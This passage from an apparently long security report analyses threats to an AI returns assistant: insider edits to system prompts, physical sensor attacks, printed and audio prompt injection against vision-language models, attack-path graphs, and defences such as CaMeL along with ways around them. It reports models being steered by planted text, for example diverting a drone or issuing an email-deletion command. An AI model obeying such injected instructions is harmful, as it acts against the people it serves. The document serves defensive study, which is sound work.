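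xAI had a review process for prompt changes, and said that it "was circumvented in this incident", as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. The company promised to publish its prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and set up a monitoring team that works around the clock. It was the second such incident in three months. The Decoder notes that xAI had attributed a prompt change in February to a former OpenAI employee.

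This is the company's own account, and it doesn't say who made the May change or how they avoided the review. But it shows that one edit to a system prompt could alter answers for the public without any change to the model. People noticed because Grok posted publicly about a subject nobody had raised. If someone changed the returns assistant's prompt so that it accepted one seller's refund terms, each affected customer would see only her own conversation.

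The system prompt is one of several controls that an insider at the retailer could use.

| Control | What a change could do | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Make the model accept one seller's refund terms | The history of releases |
| Policy articles and their index | Remove an exclusion, or bring back an old article | The articles' edit history, unless someone altered only the index |
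| Permissions | Allow refunds to a card that didn't pay for the order | The payment service's own records |
| Filters | Let through tool calls that the code used to block | A sudden fall in blocked calls |
| Logging | Remove the saved contexts that an investigator would need | A gap in the records |
| Deployment switches | Send some customers to an untested version | Different refund rates in different groups |

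A deployment switch is a setting that turns on a feature or version without a new release. It needs its own row because a team may review new code carefully but let any engineer change a switch. Logging matters because switching it off would hide changes to every other control. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that an insider could do this to prepare for a later attack.

### Malice, error and stolen credentials

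Suppose someone logged in as a prompt writer deletes the sentence that restricts refunds to the original card. The writer may be working with a fraudster, she may have removed the sentence by accident while shortening the prompt, or someone may have stolen her password. All three cases belong in the inventory's system prompt row. The retailer can't distinguish them by the changed text, and the log will show her name in each.

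xAI's statement has the same ambiguity. "Unauthorised" rules out an approved change, and the promise of new checks on employees suggests that an employee was responsible, but neither reveals a motive.

In every case, the retailer should first restore the old prompt. The next steps depend on the cause. After an error, it can add a test that fails when the sentence is missing. After a theft, it has to cancel the stolen credentials and check everything else the account could reach. If an employee was dishonest, someone else has to do the same check on her account, because she may have prepared other changes or altered the records.

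The likely causes also affect which precautions are worth having. A stronger login makes theft harder but does nothing about accidents or deliberate changes by insiders. An automatic test catches an accidental deletion, but an insider who can edit the test can get around it.

### What signatures, inventories and reviews prove

Operators can protect components with a digital signature, an inventory or a review by a second person. These provide evidence about where a component came from or who approved it, but they don't show how the model will behave.

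| Control | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The holder of a certain key signed exactly this file | That the file is harmless, or that its rightful owner used the key |
| Component inventory | Which versions the retailer chose to install | What went into each component, or what a remote server runs today |
| Two-person review | A second account approved the change | That the reviewer understood it, or that every change went through review |

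A signature would protect a model file from tampering between its publisher and the retailer, provided that the retailer checks it against the right key. The open model files that Fogel and colleagues studied circulate without signatures or any record of how someone built them, although standards for this exist in ordinary software. Signing alone wouldn't be enough, because the volunteer who converts a model would sign the converted file, and a dishonest volunteer could sign one with an altered template. The retailer would also need a verifiable record that links the converted file to the developer's original.

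Even a perfect chain of signatures does not verify the training data. A developer that unknowingly trains on 250 planted documents will still sign the finished model.

An inventory of components, sometimes called a bill of materials, is most useful after someone discovers a problem. If a package turns out to be malicious, the retailer can look up which of its systems use it and for how long they have used it. For a model, the entry may contain little more than a name and a date, because the supplier may not disclose the training data. For a tool server, the entry can record the description the retailer approved but not the code that answers each call.

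Two-person review works best on short, readable changes. A reviewer can notice a sentence missing from a system prompt or ten new lines in a template, but can't find a backdoor by reading a model's several billion weights. Review stops a lone insider or a thief with one password only if the system blocks the release of unreviewed changes, which xAI's process evidently didn't do.

Because no check on components is certain to find a backdoor, Hu and colleagues recommend controlling what the agent does, for example by limiting its permissions or asking a person to confirm risky commands. The returns assistant's refund limit is one such control, but it is stored in an environment variable, so the administrator who can change the assistant's other settings can also raise the limit. If the finance department set the limit inside the payment service instead, an insider on the assistant's team would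 need help from someone in finance to exceed it.

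## What can someone change by acting on cameras, microphones and other sensors?

Unlike suppliers and insiders, a physical adversary can influence the assistant without access to its files or settings, by changing what a sensor picks up. For example, if a customer puts a misleading label on a box, the kiosk camera photographs it accurately, so the retailer's logs show a working camera and an unaltered file.

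An attacker can alter the scene, for example with a printed pattern that makes a model misidentify an object. They can also use light, sound or radio signals to make the sensor itself register something that isn't there. If the model understands images or speech, they can show it written words or play it spoken ones. Most measurements of these attacks come from cars, drones and small robots.

### From the scene to the model

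A photograph of a returned kettle reaches the model in six stages:

1. Light reflects from the scene: the kettle, its box and anything else in view.
2. The camera's lens focuses the light on a sensor chip, which turns it into electric charge.
3. Electronics convert the charge into numbers.
4. Preprocessing software adjusts the colours, then resizes and compresses the image.
5. Code combines the image with readings from other sensors, such as a scale. Engineers call this sensor fusion.
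6. The model interprets the result.

The table shows where an adversary can act. Lidar, which many self-driving cars use, measures distance with laser pulses.

| Stage | What an adversary can do | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Place a pattern, an object or a sign in view | Something in front of the sensor |
| Sensor | Aim a laser at a camera or lidar; play ultrasound to a microphone; imitate positioning satellites; put a sticker on a lens | Line of sight for lasers; proximity for ultrasound; a transmitter for satellite signals; contact for stickers |
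| Conversion | Create false signals in the circuits with electromagnetic pulses | An antenna within a few metres |
| Preprocessing | Feed false positions to software that uses them to correct lidar scans | A transmitter |
| Fusion | Deceive the sensor that counts most, or all of them | Whatever each sensor requires |
| Model | Exploit words or patterns that survived the earlier stages | Nothing further |

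A false reading is harmful only if the later processing stages don't discard or correct it. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers to trace how such errors pass from one stage to the next. If an attacker wants a car to brake for a vehicle that doesn't exist, making one appear less than 5 metres ahead is difficult with modern lidar. A moving false vehicle farther away is more practical. If it persists over several frames, the tracking software accepts it, the prediction software projects its path into the car's own, and the planning software brakes.

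### Patterns and objects

The best-known early demonstration is *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), by Eykholt and colleagues. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier mistake it for a different sign of their choosing. This worked in 100 percent of laboratory images and 84.8 percent of video frames from a moving vehicle.

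The attacker searches for a pattern that pushes the model's calculation towards the wrong label. A pattern tuned to one photograph may fail when the camera moves, so attackers often average over many conditions, a method called expectation over transformation:

choose δ to maximise E_t[P(target label | t(scene + δ))]

Here δ is the pattern, t is one combination of distance, angle and lighting, and E_t is the average over many such combinations.

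*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) replied to the stop-sign result and, as its title indicates, disputed how widely it applied. A detector has to find the sign in the whole scene, whereas a classifier labels a picture of a sign that something else has already located.

*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted sticker that goes on the camera, so the attacker doesn't have to alter each object. At the kiosk, such a sticker could affect every customer's photograph until staff noticed it.

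### Ultrasound, lasers and false satellites

*DolphinAttack* (2017) sent voice commands to phones and smart speakers at frequencies too high for people to hear. The attacker varies the strength of an ultrasonic tone to follow the recorded command, m(t):

s(t) = (1 + m(t)) cos ωt

A perfect microphone would pick up only ultrasound, which the device's filters would remove. But a real microphone is slightly non-linear, so its output also contains a small part proportional to s²:

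s² = ½(1 + m)² + ½(1 + m)² cos 2ωt

The filters remove the second term because it is ultrasound. The first term contains m, so the recording includes a command that nobody in the room heard.

The attack worked on Siri, Alexa and several other assistants, but only at close range. *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023), a survey, puts the maximum range at about 175 cm. In a separate study, *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), commands reached an Android phone from more than three metres away and an Amazon Echo from more than two. Ultrasound fades faster than audible sound, and a detector called EarArray used this difference to recognise inaudible commands with 99 percent accuracy, according to *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023).

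Lidar calculates distance from the time t that a pulse takes to return:

distance = c × t / 2

Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond and a lidar pulse has to go out and back, so a false pulse that arrives 20 nanoseconds later than the real one would have puts the object 3 metres too far away. One false point is not enough to fake an obstacle, though. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), replaying known spoofing signals created no obstacle in Baidu's Apollo driving software, because a real vehicle returns many more points over a wider angle. *Navigating Threats* (2024) adds that an attacker has to synchronise the signal with a moving target.

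Later work had more success with other goals. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) attacked software that works out a vehicle's position from its lidar scans. In tests on real ground vehicles, it caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical lane, in three popular algorithms. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) used an antenna instead of a laser. It hid objects from a lidar in 167 of 200 attempts, at distances of up to 4 metres from a vehicle moving below 10 km/h.

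An attacker can also fake the signals from positioning satellites, first matching the genuine signals, then gradually overpowering them and shifting the reported position. Zhang, Luo and colleagues note that the attacker can often control that position only to within metres, and that vehicles usually check satellite positions against other sensors. A dishonest customer at the kiosk has little reason to use such equipment, since she can put whatever she likes in front of the camera.

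### Words in the scene

Vassilev and colleagues list pattern attacks as "evasion" under predictive AI, and indirect prompt injection under generative AI. Both entries apply to the kiosk because the same model identifies objects and reads the words on them.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested printed words as an attack on systems that use a vision-language model, which accepts images and text. They assumed the attacker knew the system prompt and could query the model. A second language model proposed short phrases, and an optimiser chose the phrase and colours that worked best across a set of images. The table shows how often the vision-language model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The first three rows are for images the optimiser had not used.

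| Task and attacker's goal | Setting | GPT-4o without sign | GPT-4o with sign | InternVL2.5 without sign | InternVL2.5 with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone picks the unsafe roof | Simulated images | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone identifies the wrong car as its target | Simulated images | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Car takes a dangerous action | Street photographs, sign added digitally | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
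| Small robot drives on, sign on the obstacle | Printed sign | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small robot drives on, sign beside the route | Printed sign | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL2.5 often made the mistake even without a sign, so the sign's effect on that model is smaller than the figure in the last column. Of the systems tested, only the small robot was physical. In simulated flights, where the view changed as the drone moved, a sign diverted the drone to the unsafe roof in 92 percent of runs.

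Wording mattered more than appearance, but both had an effect. In the landing task, an unsuitable phrase in optimised colours misled GPT-4o 6.3 percent of the time. Better phrases misled it 25.5 percent of the time in plain colours and 72.8 percent of the time in optimised ones.

Some of the signs worked as false evidence rather than as commands. To mislead the drone that was looking for a police car, the researchers put the name of the police force on a civilian car. The robot's sign was an instruction to proceed, but GPT-4o treated it as evidence. The model noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but took the sign as "suggesting it is safe to move forward".

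Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, gave the attacker less information. The attacker didn't know the user's question and couldn't query the deployed system, but could find out public details such as the system's name. The researchers put printed instructions in view of a small camera-equipped vehicle and tested six models. They counted an attack as successful if the output contained the attacker's chosen word, such as "stop". The table gives the average success rate across the six models.

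| Condition | Favourable | Intermediate | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 93.2% at 1 m | 76.5% at 3 m | 23.0% at 5 m |
| Viewing angle | 91.5% at 0° | 70.5% at 45° | 14.7% at 60° |
| Motion blur | 91.5%, clear | 76.7%, moderate | 41.2%, blurry |
| Light | 90.8% by day | 89.0% at dusk | 85.5% at night |

The paper calls the attack "highly robust" to changes in viewpoint, but at a 60° angle it succeeded only 3 to 31 percent of the time, depending on the model. Distance protects a moving vehicle only temporarily, because the words appear larger as it approaches. Darkness provided little protection.

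A model that reads text in images well may be easier to mislead in this way. In simulation, the attack succeeded only 16 to 35 percent of the time against Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Ling and colleagues attribute to the model's weaker reading of such text. Neither study tested models from 2026, which may be better both at reading this text and at ignoring it.

Researchers have extended the idea to wearable cameras and to sound. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) points out that if a person relies on an assistant to describe her surroundings, text in the scene can lead her into danger. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) adds a hidden instruction to a user's speech and the background noise:

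y(t) = x_b(t) + x_adv(t)

Here x_b is the ordinary sound and x_adv is the sound the attacker adds. People hear harmless noise, but the model recovers the instruction. This attack exploits the model's ability to pick out speech that people miss, whereas DolphinAttack exploited a quirk of the microphone. In an example from *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026), a user asks for a transcript and the assistant responds with a command to delete all emails.

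### Why attacks on commercial cars mostly failed

The vehicle tests above used research software or small robots. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024. They reproduced three published attacks that use printed patches to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph sign. Manufacturers keep their recognition software secret, so the researchers designed the patches on two public recognition models. They then drove past each sign at 5 mph on sunny afternoons, three times for each combination of car, sign, attack and public model.

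The attacks failed in 28 of the 30 combinations. The other two, both against stop-sign recognition in the same car, worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers' transfer tests.

An earlier study, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), reported consistent success against a commercial car. One of the three attacks that Wang and colleagues reproduced had also worked on an unnamed car in its original paper. It failed on all four cars they tested, so success against one car is weak evidence that an attack will work on others.

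Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is a major reason for the failures. They showed each car a sign for a second or more, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still reacted as if the sign were there. A patch that hides a sign therefore has to work at every moment when the car could recognise it, whereas a fake sign has to work only once. If there are m such moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability f, then

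hiding a sign = fᵐ

making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

If f is 50 percent and m is 5, the formulas give 3.1 and 96.9 percent. They treat the moments as independent, but successive views of the same patch are similar, so the real gap is probably smaller.

When the researchers applied a version of the first formula to results at different distances, one attack's success rate fell from 56.8 to 6.6 percent, even against the model it was designed for. For attacks transferred to other public models, the average success rate fell from 39.1 to 12.6 percent.

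But memory can't explain all the failures. All six stop-sign attacks failed on the one car that didn't remember signs, and the only car the patches fooled did remember them. Those failures are more likely due to differences between the public models and the manufacturers' software, because a pattern tuned to one model may have no effect on another. The tests on real cars covered only hiding attacks, so the 6.67 percent rate doesn't apply to fake signs.

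These failures are little reassurance for the kiosk, because written instructions depend less on a particular model's internal calculations. Ling and colleagues' signs worked on most of the ten models tested in simulation.

### A label at the kiosk

The customer positions the item, so she can show the camera a label at close range, face-on and in good light, which were the best conditions in Ling and colleagues' tests. Her own label is a direct route, and text that a seller prints on the packaging is an indirect one.

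The retailer has to consider what each label states as well as what it asks for.

| Label in view | As evidence | As an instruction | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Factory sealed" | Says that nobody has opened the box | None | Opening the box |
| A sentence telling the assistant to pay a refund | None | Asks for a payment | A filter for instructions |
| "Inspected in store, refund due" | Says that staff have checked the item | Implies that the assistant should pay | The store's own inspection record |

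The assistant can't ignore all text, because it needs the brand and serial number. Burbano and colleagues raise a similar objection to removing text from a vehicle's view, since a person directing traffic may hold up a sign the vehicle needs to obey. The retailer could treat the photograph like the tracking page, with a separate model call that returns only the item type, visible damage and serial number. But a "factory sealed" label could still affect the model's judgement of the item's condition.

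Taking several photographs from different sides could make the system harder or easier to deceive, depending on how the code combines them. If one photograph of damage is enough to refuse a refund, the customer has to hide the damage in every photograph, but if one photograph of an intact seal is enough to approve it, she needs only one in which the seal looks intact.

### When a second sensor helps

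A second sensor is most useful when the attacker can't easily deceive it along with the first. The chance of deceiving both is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

If an attack on either of two sensors succeeds 30 percent of the time and the outcomes are independent, both sensors fail only 9 percent of the time. If one object can fool both, the second sensor almost always fails when the first does, so it adds almost no protection.

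Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, show how a second sensor can help. Their laser attack on lidar makes a vehicle miscalculate its position even in places with many landmarks, where earlier attacks often failed. But the laser doesn't affect the vehicle's motion sensors, so the researchers could detect the attack and reduce the error by comparing the position calculated from lidar with the movement those sensors recorded.

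By contrast, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, designed a 3D-printed object that driving software failed to detect with either the camera or the lidar. The attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time across several types of object and methods of combining the sensor data. It needed no transmitter because both sensors recorded the same object.

An attacker may not have to deceive both the camera and the lidar. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) used the camera alone to attack models that combine camera and lidar data, although the camera usually contributes less to the result. A system that combines data from two sensors therefore doesn't necessarily require them to agree. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026) proposes using an infrared laser on the camera while sending false pulses to the lidar, from 10 to 100 metres away, so that both detect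 the same non-existent object. The proposed attack has no measured success rate.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues reviewed 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, only four of which had been tested against a system with sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors. Success rates from single-sensor tests may therefore overstate how well the attacks work on vehicles that use sensor fusion.

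Adding a scale to the kiosk would help against someone who puts a sticker on the camera lens, because the sticker doesn't change the weight. The scale would also catch a customer who returns an empty kettle box. But a brick of the right weight would get past both the camera and the scale, just as it would get past the warehouse's label scan. To catch the brick, an employee has to open the box before the assistant pays the refund.

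## How are inputs joined into attack paths, ranked and tested?

The inventory lists inputs one at a time, but an attack usually passes through several parts of the system before it does harm. For example, a marketplace seller's listing goes through a nightly import, an order record and the model before it can affect a refund. Engineers can draw these routes as a directed graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges).

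### Drawing the graph

An edge from one node to another means the first can affect the second. In the returns assistant's graph, the people who write the inputs are on the left, next to stores such as the mailbox and the product catalogue. The five actions, from paying a refund to opening a web page, are on the right. The context, the model's output, and the code that carries out each action are in the middle. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also label each edge with the attacker's technique and anything it depends on, and mark the edges where a defence could interrupt it.

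To find what an attacker can reach, an engineer marks the inputs the attacker can write to, then marks every node their arrows lead to, and continues from each newly marked node until there are no more to mark. In the returns assistant, all five kinds of attacker can reach all five actions, because the model can request any tool once an attacker's text is in its context, and the supplier of the weights can reach the actions without putting text there.

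That result is a warning about the design, but it doesn't help the retailer decide what to fix first. The routes do differ in length. For each attacker's role, the table shows the shortest route to a refund from an input that role provides.

| Attacker | Route to a refund | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Chat message → context → model output → refund code → refund | 4 |
| Carrier | Tracking page → context → model output → refund code → refund | 4 |
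| Marketplace seller | Listing form → catalogue → order record → context → model output → refund code → refund | 6 |
| Policy editor | Article → index → context → model output → refund code → refund | 5 |
| Someone who places an object at the kiosk | Object → photograph → context → model output → refund code → refund | 5 |
| Model's supplier | Weights → model output → refund code → refund | 3 |
| Administrator | Environment variable → refund code → refund | 2 |

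If the administrator raises the refund limit, no money is paid out until someone requests a large refund. In a plain graph, each arrow is enough on its own, so the engineers need a special mark for nodes that require two inputs together, as this one does and as a backdoor and its trigger do.

### The loop through memory

Dehghantanha and Homayoun draw their graph without loops, but an assistant that writes its own notes has one:

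context → model output → note-saving code → memory entry → context

The seller's false claim about 50% refunds took this path between March and May. The path has eight edges from the forwarded message to the payment.

The search for reachable actions still works because it marks each node only once. However, the loop doesn't show when each step happens, so the graph shows that the seller's message can affect a refund, but not that it can do so in a session where the message is absent.

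Engineers can solve this by drawing a copy of the graph for each session and using memory entries to link one copy to the next. They can then see that the March message reaches the April and May sessions, and every later session that loads the note or anything derived from it.

### Counting edges

Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a single number for the whole graph, the privilege-escalation distance (PED). If U is the set of untrusted inputs and Π the set of privileged actions, then

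PED = min dist(u, π), over every u in U and π in Π

Here dist is the number of edges on the shortest path. A higher PED is supposed to mean that an attacker faces more barriers. The returns assistant has a PED of 4, measured from either the chat message or the tracking page, assuming the retailer trusts its administrators and the model's supplier. If the retailer stops trusting the supplier, the PED falls to 3 even though the system has not changed.

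The number also depends on how someone draws the graph. Merging the context and the model's output into one node would shorten most of the routes by an edge, so only graphs drawn by the same rules are comparable.

A more serious weakness is that PED treats every edge as equally hard to cross. Suppose one path has two edges, which an attack crosses with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, and another has four edges at 0.8 each:

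0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

PED ranks the two-edge path as more dangerous, although an attack on the four-edge path is about 20 times as likely to succeed. Steps that pass everything along make a path longer but no safer. For example, if the retailer uses a separate model call to read the tracking page, a false delivery date still gets through almost every time.

The definition allows edges to have different weights, which can fix this problem. If each edge has weight −ln p, where p is the chance of crossing it, the weights along a path add up to the negative logarithm of the product of those chances. An ordinary shortest-path search then finds the most likely path. In the example, the two-edge path has a total weight of 3.9 and the four-edge path has a total weight of 0.9.

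As with the four stages of an outside text, multiplying the probabilities along a path is exact only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. A team is likely to test each edge separately and multiply the results, which treats the edges as independent and can make a path look safer than it is. For example, a second model that has to approve each refund adds little protection if it reads the same text and has the same weaknesses as the first, just as a second sensor adds little when one object can fool both.

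Multiplying the best rate for each stage can also overstate the risk, because the wording that is best for retrieval may be poor at misleading the model. The only way to check is to test whole paths.

### Damage and effort

Probability leaves out how much harm an attack does and how much work it takes. Manadhata and colleagues included both by weighting every method, channel and data item in their attack surface:

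contribution = damage potential / effort

By "effort" they mean the work of acquiring the access rights needed to use the resource.

*Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Enterprise Software* (Manadhata, Karabulut and Wing) applies the damage-to-effort ratio to a service made by the software company SAP. It assigns a damage value of 35 to each input parameter and 1 to each call to another system, based on how severe SAP had judged the related attacks. A method with two parameters and three such calls has a total damage value of 2 × 35 + 3 × 1 = 73. If anyone can use the method, effort is 1 and the ratio is 73. If only other parts of the platform can use it, effort is 18 and the ratio is about 4.

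This way of measuring effort would badly underrate the risk to the refund code in the returns assistant. Only the assistant can call that code, so it would count as internal and as taking high effort to attack. The access rights stop a customer's browser from calling the code directly, but she can still mislead the assistant into calling it by typing a message.

Her effort depends on how often she has to try, because the model may refuse a request nine times and accept it the tenth. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the average number of attempts before a success is 1/p. One way to adapt the idea is therefore

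effort = a + c / p

where a is the cost of getting access and c is the cost of one attempt. Suppose a customer's message works 1 percent of the time and takes a minute to send, while a seller's product name works 5 percent of the time but has to wait for the nightly import. The customer needs about 100 minutes on average and the seller needs 20 days, even though his text is five times as likely to work on any one attempt.

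The formula assumes that p stays the same, but real attackers learn from failures, and some requests may never work. It also leaves out the risk of being caught. Once an attacker has found wording that works reliably, they can reuse it with very little effort.

Manadhata and colleagues avoided estimating p by assuming that every method has an exploitable flaw, since nobody can predict which ones do. This resembles the advice to assume that a model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. The assumption is useful for deciding what the code should allow. Measured rates are more useful for deciding which of the remaining paths to work on first.

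Adding up the ratios can also mislead, as Manadhata and colleagues acknowledge. A system with 1,000 entry points at a ratio of 1 scores worse than one with a single entry point at 999, although the first seems safer. The researchers expected people to compare only similar systems, where such extremes are unlikely. In the returns assistant, one refund tool can matter more than everything else combined, so the retailer should rank individual paths rather than rely on a total.

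### Rules that cut paths

Some design rules forbid certain paths. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. In the graph of such a system, private data and an outsider's text enter the same context, and a path leads from that context to the outside. Removing any one of the three elements breaks the attack path.

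The returns assistant has all three. It reads customers' records, takes in email and tracking pages, and can send data out by email or in a page request. Willison's rule covers only data theft, though, and a wrongful refund can happen without any data leaving.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. It says that an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

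- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as a person's approval. The retailer could drop any of them, but it would lose much more by dropping some than others.

| Property removed | What the retailer would change | What it would lose |
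|---|---|---|
| A | Let the assistant read only the retailer's own verified records | Conversations with customers |
| B | Remove orders, customer notes and the payment service | Help with a particular return |
| C | Have staff approve each refund and email | Speed, and staff time |

Only the third leaves a useful returns assistant. Meta's example travel assistant works this way, with a person confirming bookings and payments. It also can't open web addresses it made up, which stops the leak through page requests. Meta warns that people may approve requests without reading them and doesn't treat the rule as sufficient protection.

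Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because it includes changes of state. He later added an objection, which is reproduced in a discussion thread about the post (*New prompt injection papers*, 2025). Meta's diagram had marked the combination of untrusted input (A) and the power to change something (C) as "safe", but an agent with both can do harm even if it has no private data. For example, a version of the assistant that only booked courier collections could send vans to the wrong addresses.

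The rule applies to one session and assumes that a new session starts with a fresh context. But the returns assistant loads notes from earlier sessions, so a session that reads no email can still contain the seller's claim. The retailer therefore has to treat a note as untrustworthy input if any session that contributed to it had property A.

### Separating control from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, cuts edges more selectively. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later paper that builds on it, describes a design with two models and an interpreter, which is ordinary code that runs a program line by line:

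1. A privileged model reads the user's request, which the design treats as trusted, and writes a short program that sets out the steps. It never sees the untrusted data.
2. The interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When a step needs information from an untrusted text, a quarantined model extracts it. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter stores each extracted value with a tag that records where it came from and who may read it.
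5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the values and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

For the kettle, the program might fetch the tracking page, extract the delivery status, and request a refund if the parcel has arrived. If the carrier's page contains an instruction to email customer records to an outsider, the program won't send them, because it has no step for doing so. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, meaning that untrusted data can determine which branch of the program runs but can't add a new one.

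A false delivery status can therefore still trigger the refund, because the program has a branch for delivered parcels and takes it based on the carrier's page. A policy could stop this by also requiring confirmation from the warehouse.

The trusted request is a bigger problem for the retailer, because it comes from the customer, who may be the attacker. The retailer could write the program itself and treat the customer's message as data, but the assistant would then handle only the kinds of request the retailer had planned for. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identifies a general limit of this kind. A planner that can't read untrusted data can't plan a task whose steps are written in that data. For example, a customer might ask the assistant to follow the instructions in a carrier's claims email.

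Published accounts differ on how much this protection reduces task completion. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark at comparable task performance. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL and found that it blocked every attack with the policy checks on, but its usefulness collapsed. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5. A benchmark score for CaMeL is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which policies were in force.

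The reruns also exposed a way around the separation. When one task told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool and let the file's contents determine which branches ran. The file added no new steps to the program, but an attacker who controlled the file could still select any tool.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found another gap, which appears when several agents work together, even if CaMeL protects each one. In their demonstration, a user asks the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants over Slack, a messaging service. One agent reads the applicant database, where an attacker has planted an instruction, and a coordinating agent passes the summary to a third agent that sends messages. The third agent treats everything from the coordinator as a trusted request, so its privileged model follows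 the planted instruction and adds an email to the attacker. In the graph, text that was data inside one agent becomes instructions on the edge to the next.

The proposed remedy sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On a benchmark with multiple agents, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and 0.0 percent with the separate channels. The version with separate channels completed fewer tasks, but the loss was modest for the strongest models. The tests ran without data policies, so the loss could be larger in a real product.

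Even a correct implementation leaves some routes open. *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that CaMeL depends on correctly written policies, and that an attacker may combine individually permitted flows. For the retailer, one policy might let the assistant put a customer's address in her notes, and another might let staff sessions include notes in emails to carriers.

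### Following markers through the system

A graph drawn from documents and captured calls may have missing edges. One test is to plant harmless markers and see where they turn up:

1. The engineers open test accounts for a customer and a seller, and arrange a test parcel with the carrier.
2. They put a different random word in each input, such as the product name, the delivery note, the email subject and the customer's name.
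3. They run ordinary conversations and save every context, tool call, memory entry and outgoing message.
4. They search the saved material for the words and compare each result with the graph.

If a marker appears somewhere unexpected, the graph is missing an edge. For example, if the marker word from the delivery note appears in a staff member's weekly summary, the graph should include a path from the delivery note to a session with staff authority.

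A missing marker is weaker evidence, because the model may drop a meaningless word when it condenses a chat but keep a plausible claim. The engineers should therefore also plant invented facts, such as an unusual colour for the kettle. Some inputs, such as the browser's language header, affect the context without appearing in it. To find these, the engineers have to change one input at a time and compare the resulting contexts.

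They should also compare the graph with logs of live sessions. Every segment in a logged context should match a row in the inventory, and every tool call should match an action in the graph. Manadhata and colleagues needed a similar step when they measured two file-transfer servers. They found entry points by analysing the source code but had to watch the running programs to identify the channels and stored data.

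Two separate searches can also give a rough estimate of what both have missed. Suppose the first team lists 20 inputs, a second team working only from logs and markers finds 16, and 14 are on both lists. The second team found 14 of the first team's 20, or 70 percent. If it found the same share of all inputs, the total is

20 × 16 / 14 ≈ 23

Together the teams have listed 22 inputs, so about one is missing. This method, which biologists use to estimate animal populations, gives too low a total if some inputs are hard for both teams to find. That is likely here, so the retailer should treat the result as a minimum.

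### Searching for paths with VeriGrey

Markers show where text can go, but not whether a model will act on it. Zhang and colleagues' tool, VeriGrey, searches for texts that cause harmful actions. It adapts grey-box fuzzing, in which a program makes many small changes to an input, observes part of what the software does, and keeps the versions that lead to new behaviour.

VeriGrey detects new behaviour in an agent by recording which tools the agent calls and in what order. Tests of ordinary software usually check whether a different part of the code ran, but this doesn't work for an agent, because the same few lines of code can carry out very different decisions by the model. If a planted text fails but leads to a new sequence of calls, VeriGrey keeps it and tries variations of it. A language model writes these variations and links each one to the user's task.

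Zhang and colleagues ran VeriGrey on AgentDojo with up to 100 runs for each user task, and measured the share of the attacker's goals it achieved at least once. They compared it with a simpler tool that rewrote texts without using the tool calls or linking the texts to the user's task. With GPT-4.1, VeriGrey achieved 70.7 percent of the goals and the simpler tool achieved 37.7 percent. The gap was smaller with Gemini 2.5 Flash (47.4 and 36.8 percent). They built the simpler tool themselves because the published system it imitates was unavailable, so the comparison may overstate VeriGrey's advantage.

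They also switched off each part of the method in turn. Without the feedback from tool calls, the result with GPT-4.1 fell to 59.6 percent. Without the link to the user's task, it fell to 44.0 percent, so plausible wording contributed more than the feedback. The feedback helped most with attacks that needed many steps.

The table shows what happened on about a third of the tasks when the researchers added defences to GPT-4.1.

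| Defence | User tasks completed, no attack | Attacker's goals achieved by the simpler tool | Attacker's goals achieved by VeriGrey |
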